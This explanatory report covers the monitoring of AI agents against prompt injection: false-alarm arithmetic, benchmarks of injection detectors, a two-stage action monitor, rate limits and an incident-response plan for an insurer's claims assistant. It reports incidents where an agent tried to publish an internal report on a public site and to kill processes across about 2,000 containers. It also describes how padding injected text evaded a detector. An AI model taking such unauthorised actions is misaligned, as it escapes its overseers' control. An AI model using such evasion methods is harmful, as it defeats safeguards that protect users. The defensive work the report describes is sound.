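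### Why most alerts are false alarms

As with scanners for malicious models, the rarity of attacks means that most alerts can be false. Suppose a product receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of which are attacks. Its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. The expected number of alerts is

100 × 0.99 + 999,900 × 0.01 = 99 + 9,999 = 10,098.

Only about 1 alert in 100 is real. If each takes five minutes to check, checking all of the roughly 10,000 alerts would take about 840 hours. A team with much less time than that would have to skip most of the alerts, including most of the real ones.

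Published accuracy figures can hide how many of a detector's alerts are false, because test sets usually contain a much higher share of attacks than real traffic. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), 89.3% of one detector's alerts were correct when there were nine harmless inputs for each injection. With 999 harmless inputs per injection, that share would fall to 7.0%.

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They then calculated how several detectors would perform if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions. One simple detector, which used the names of tools and general features such as the number of calls, would raise 12.2 false alerts for every real one. If all the harmless sessions were clearly harmless, 11.7% of its alerts would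 be real, but if they all resembled attacks, only 3.9% would be.

A builder can reduce false alarms by requiring two signals to agree or by checking only the actions that could do serious damage. In the example with 1,000,000 requests, suppose a second detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, independently of the first. Suppose also that 20,000 of the requests, including 80 attacks, lead to a payment.

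| What triggers an alert | Alerts | Real alerts | Share that are real | Attacks without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector, all requests | 10,098 | 99 | 1% | 1 |
| Both detectors, all requests | 189 | 89 | 47% | 11 |
| First detector, payments only | 278 | 79 | 28% | 21 |
| Both detectors, payments only | 73 | 71 | 97% | 29 |

The setup in the last row takes less than 1% of the work of the first, but it misses 29 attacks instead of 1. Twenty of those never attempt a payment, so the insurer would need other controls for them, such as ownership checks on policy lookups. The real improvement would also be smaller if the two detectors made the same mistakes. For example, a long legal letter might trigger both, and a reworded injection might get past both. A text filter and a rule about payment patterns therefore make a better pair than two filters that read the same text, because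 they are more likely to fail on different cases.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which discusses defences against faked audio and video, also recommends concentrating checks on high-value decisions. In its example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of genuine interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are correct. If attacks are ten times rarer, the defence has to wrongly interrupt only 0.1% of genuine interactions to keep about the same share of its interventions correct.

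Some signals produce almost no false alarms. The insurer could create a policy for an invented customer and alert someone whenever the assistant tries to read it. No genuine claim would need that policy, so any attempt would indicate an attack or a serious bug.

### How well monitors work in practice

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode lets the agent take actions that can do little harm, such as reading a file, without a check. A model reviews all other actions. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, and if it would block the action, it reasons more carefully before making a final decision. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not web pages, files or the agent's explanations, so a prompt injection in a web page can't reach it directly.

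| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but let more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from under 10% to about 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

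At these rates, a million checked actions that included 100 dangerous ones would produce about 4,000 wrong blocks and 83 correct ones. Auto mode handles most blocks without a person. The agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, the system stops the agent and asks the user. A builder can accept many more false alarms when each one only makes the agent retry than when an analyst has to investigate it.

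People can catch fewer dangerous actions than such a monitor. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one request for approval contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Even so, the insurer shouldn't assume that a handler who approves payments all day will notice a false one.

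A monitor that works well on one product may do poorly on another. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a set of instructions published by Meta that has a language model judge whether an agent's action serves the user's request. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, AlignmentCheck flagged 88.3% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of harmless ones from the AgentDojo benchmark. On a second benchmark, it flagged 31.3% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, 32% of its alerts would be correct on the first benchmark and 5.4% on the second.

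Detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on the second benchmark did no better than chance on AgentDojo. Some of them relied partly on the length of tool outputs, so an attacker could easily evade them. Adding 1,200 characters to each injected text cut one detector's catch rate from 77.1% to 3.3%. The researchers did not check whether the longer injections would still hijack an agent.

Liu found similar differences among 15 detectors that scan text for injections. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in the BIPIA benchmark but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on full examples from BIPIA. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on the two agent benchmarks, caught 82.2% and 100% of the injections in them but 37.7% of those in BIPIA. The tests used only fixed attacks, so an attacker who adapts to a detector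 would probably get past it more often. The insurer should test detectors on its own invoices, policies and tool outputs before choosing one.

AI monitoring can produce mostly correct alerts about conventional attacks on computer networks. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers judged 80.1% of 1,088 alerts to be correct. Customers chose which alerts to grade, and the figure doesn't include attacks the system missed.

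### Incidents that monitoring caught and missed

Auto mode has stopped harmful actions at Anthropic. In one case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The monitor blocked this and prompted the user for instructions. In another, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 containers and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Neither case involved an attack, but the monitor assessed the action itself, so it could also stop some actions caused by an attacker.

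Meta's monitoring missed the abuse of its account-recovery assistant for about 44 days. Krebs on Security reports that instructions for the attack began to spread on Telegram on 31 May, the day Meta discovered the vulnerability, so Meta may have learned of the problem from this publicity before it received any alert.

Meta's count of affected people averages about 460 a day over that period. On a service as large as Instagram, that would probably be too few to notice among all password resets. Meta might have had a better chance of noticing the attack if it had tracked how often the assistant linked a new email address and then sent a reset code to it. It could also have sent a warning to the old address and waited before allowing the reset. Some victims would then have reported the attack themselves.

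The insurer can apply the same idea to its payments. A few dozen false claims might go unnoticed in a daily total, but they would be easier to find in a count of payments just under 500 euros, grouped by repairer and by policy.

### Limiting the number of attempts

Attackers often need many attempts to find an input that works, so a rate limit gives the builder more time to notice the attack. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 attempts takes nearly seven days at one attempt a minute. The delay helps only if someone monitors failed attempts and can suspend the account before the attack succeeds.

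The message limit should reflect normal use. If genuine claimants rarely send more than 20 messages a day, the insurer could set the limit there and let a handler raise it on request. An attacker with a 1% success rate would probably succeed within 300 attempts, which take five hours at one a minute but 15 days at 20 a day.

An attacker with 100 accounts could make the 10,000 attempts in under two hours without exceeding a limit of one per minute per account. OWASP therefore recommends an overall limit and limits on tool calls in addition to per-user limits. If reaching the overall limit shut the service down, an attacker could block genuine claimants, so the insurer should send claims to handlers when the assistant reaches that limit.

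A rate limit does not slow attackers who practise elsewhere. It also does little against a hidden instruction in an invoice template that many claimants upload, because each upload comes from a different, genuine customer. To detect this kind of attack, the insurer has to look for the same text or the same repairer across claims.

### Responding to an incident

Suppose an update to the claims assistant mistakenly gives the full text of invoices to the model that has tools. A week later, an alert shows that the application has refused five lookups of other customers' policies during one claim. The claimant's invoice contains hidden instructions. The insurer could respond as follows:

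1. **Stop the session.** The engineer on call freezes the session and cuts off its access to tools. OWASP advises that this control must work without the agent's cooperation, so telling the assistant to stop is not enough.
2. **Disable the affected tools.** The insurer turns off automatic payments and policy lookups for all claims and sends new claims to handlers. Guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre matches this step to the type of incident: disconnect the data source after a leak, block the malicious document after an injection, and remove tools or make them read-only after misuse.
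3. **Revoke keys.** The insurer replaces the credentials that the assistant's tools used, unless the logs rule out any exposure.
4. **Preserve the evidence.** It copies the conversation, raw outputs, memories, retrieval index and settings, and suspends the automatic deletion of logs. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends taking copies before containing the incident. If money or data is still leaving, however, the insurer should stop that first. Freezing the session without deleting it avoids most of this conflict.
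5. **Find the other cases.** A search for the hidden text finds it in 14 claims from the same repairer. The code refused every forbidden lookup, but three claim files contain false notes, and a handler relied on one of them to approve a payment.
6. **Restore a known state.** The insurer returns to the version before the update and removes the false notes and any memories that came from the invoices.
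7. **Replay the attack.** Testers run all 14 invoices repeatedly against the restored version, then the whole test suite. The insurer turns lookups back on first and payments a few days later, with closer monitoring for both.
8. **Notify others.** The insurer sends the attack to its model provider, which can look for it elsewhere and search its own records. It also contacts the affected claimants and any regulator that the law requires it to inform.

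Meta's incident shows why a builder should replay the attack before announcing a fix. A spokesperson said on a Monday that the company had fixed the problem. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, and people in the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Attackers may have taken some of those accounts earlier, so the reports don't prove the fix failed, but a documented replay would have let Meta answer them clearly.

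Several laws with different reporting deadlines can apply to one incident. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that, in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation covers breaches of personal data, while the Digital Operational Resilience Act covers financial institutions. The insurer's lawyers should put the deadlines and contact details in the response plan, because some deadlines leave no time for research once an incident has happened.

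The coalition also recommends reviewing an incident within one to two weeks of resolving it and holding a practice exercise every quarter. For an exercise, the insurer could plant a harmless test invoice without warning the people on call, then measure how long they take to notice the refused lookups, turn off payments and find every other claim that contains the same text.
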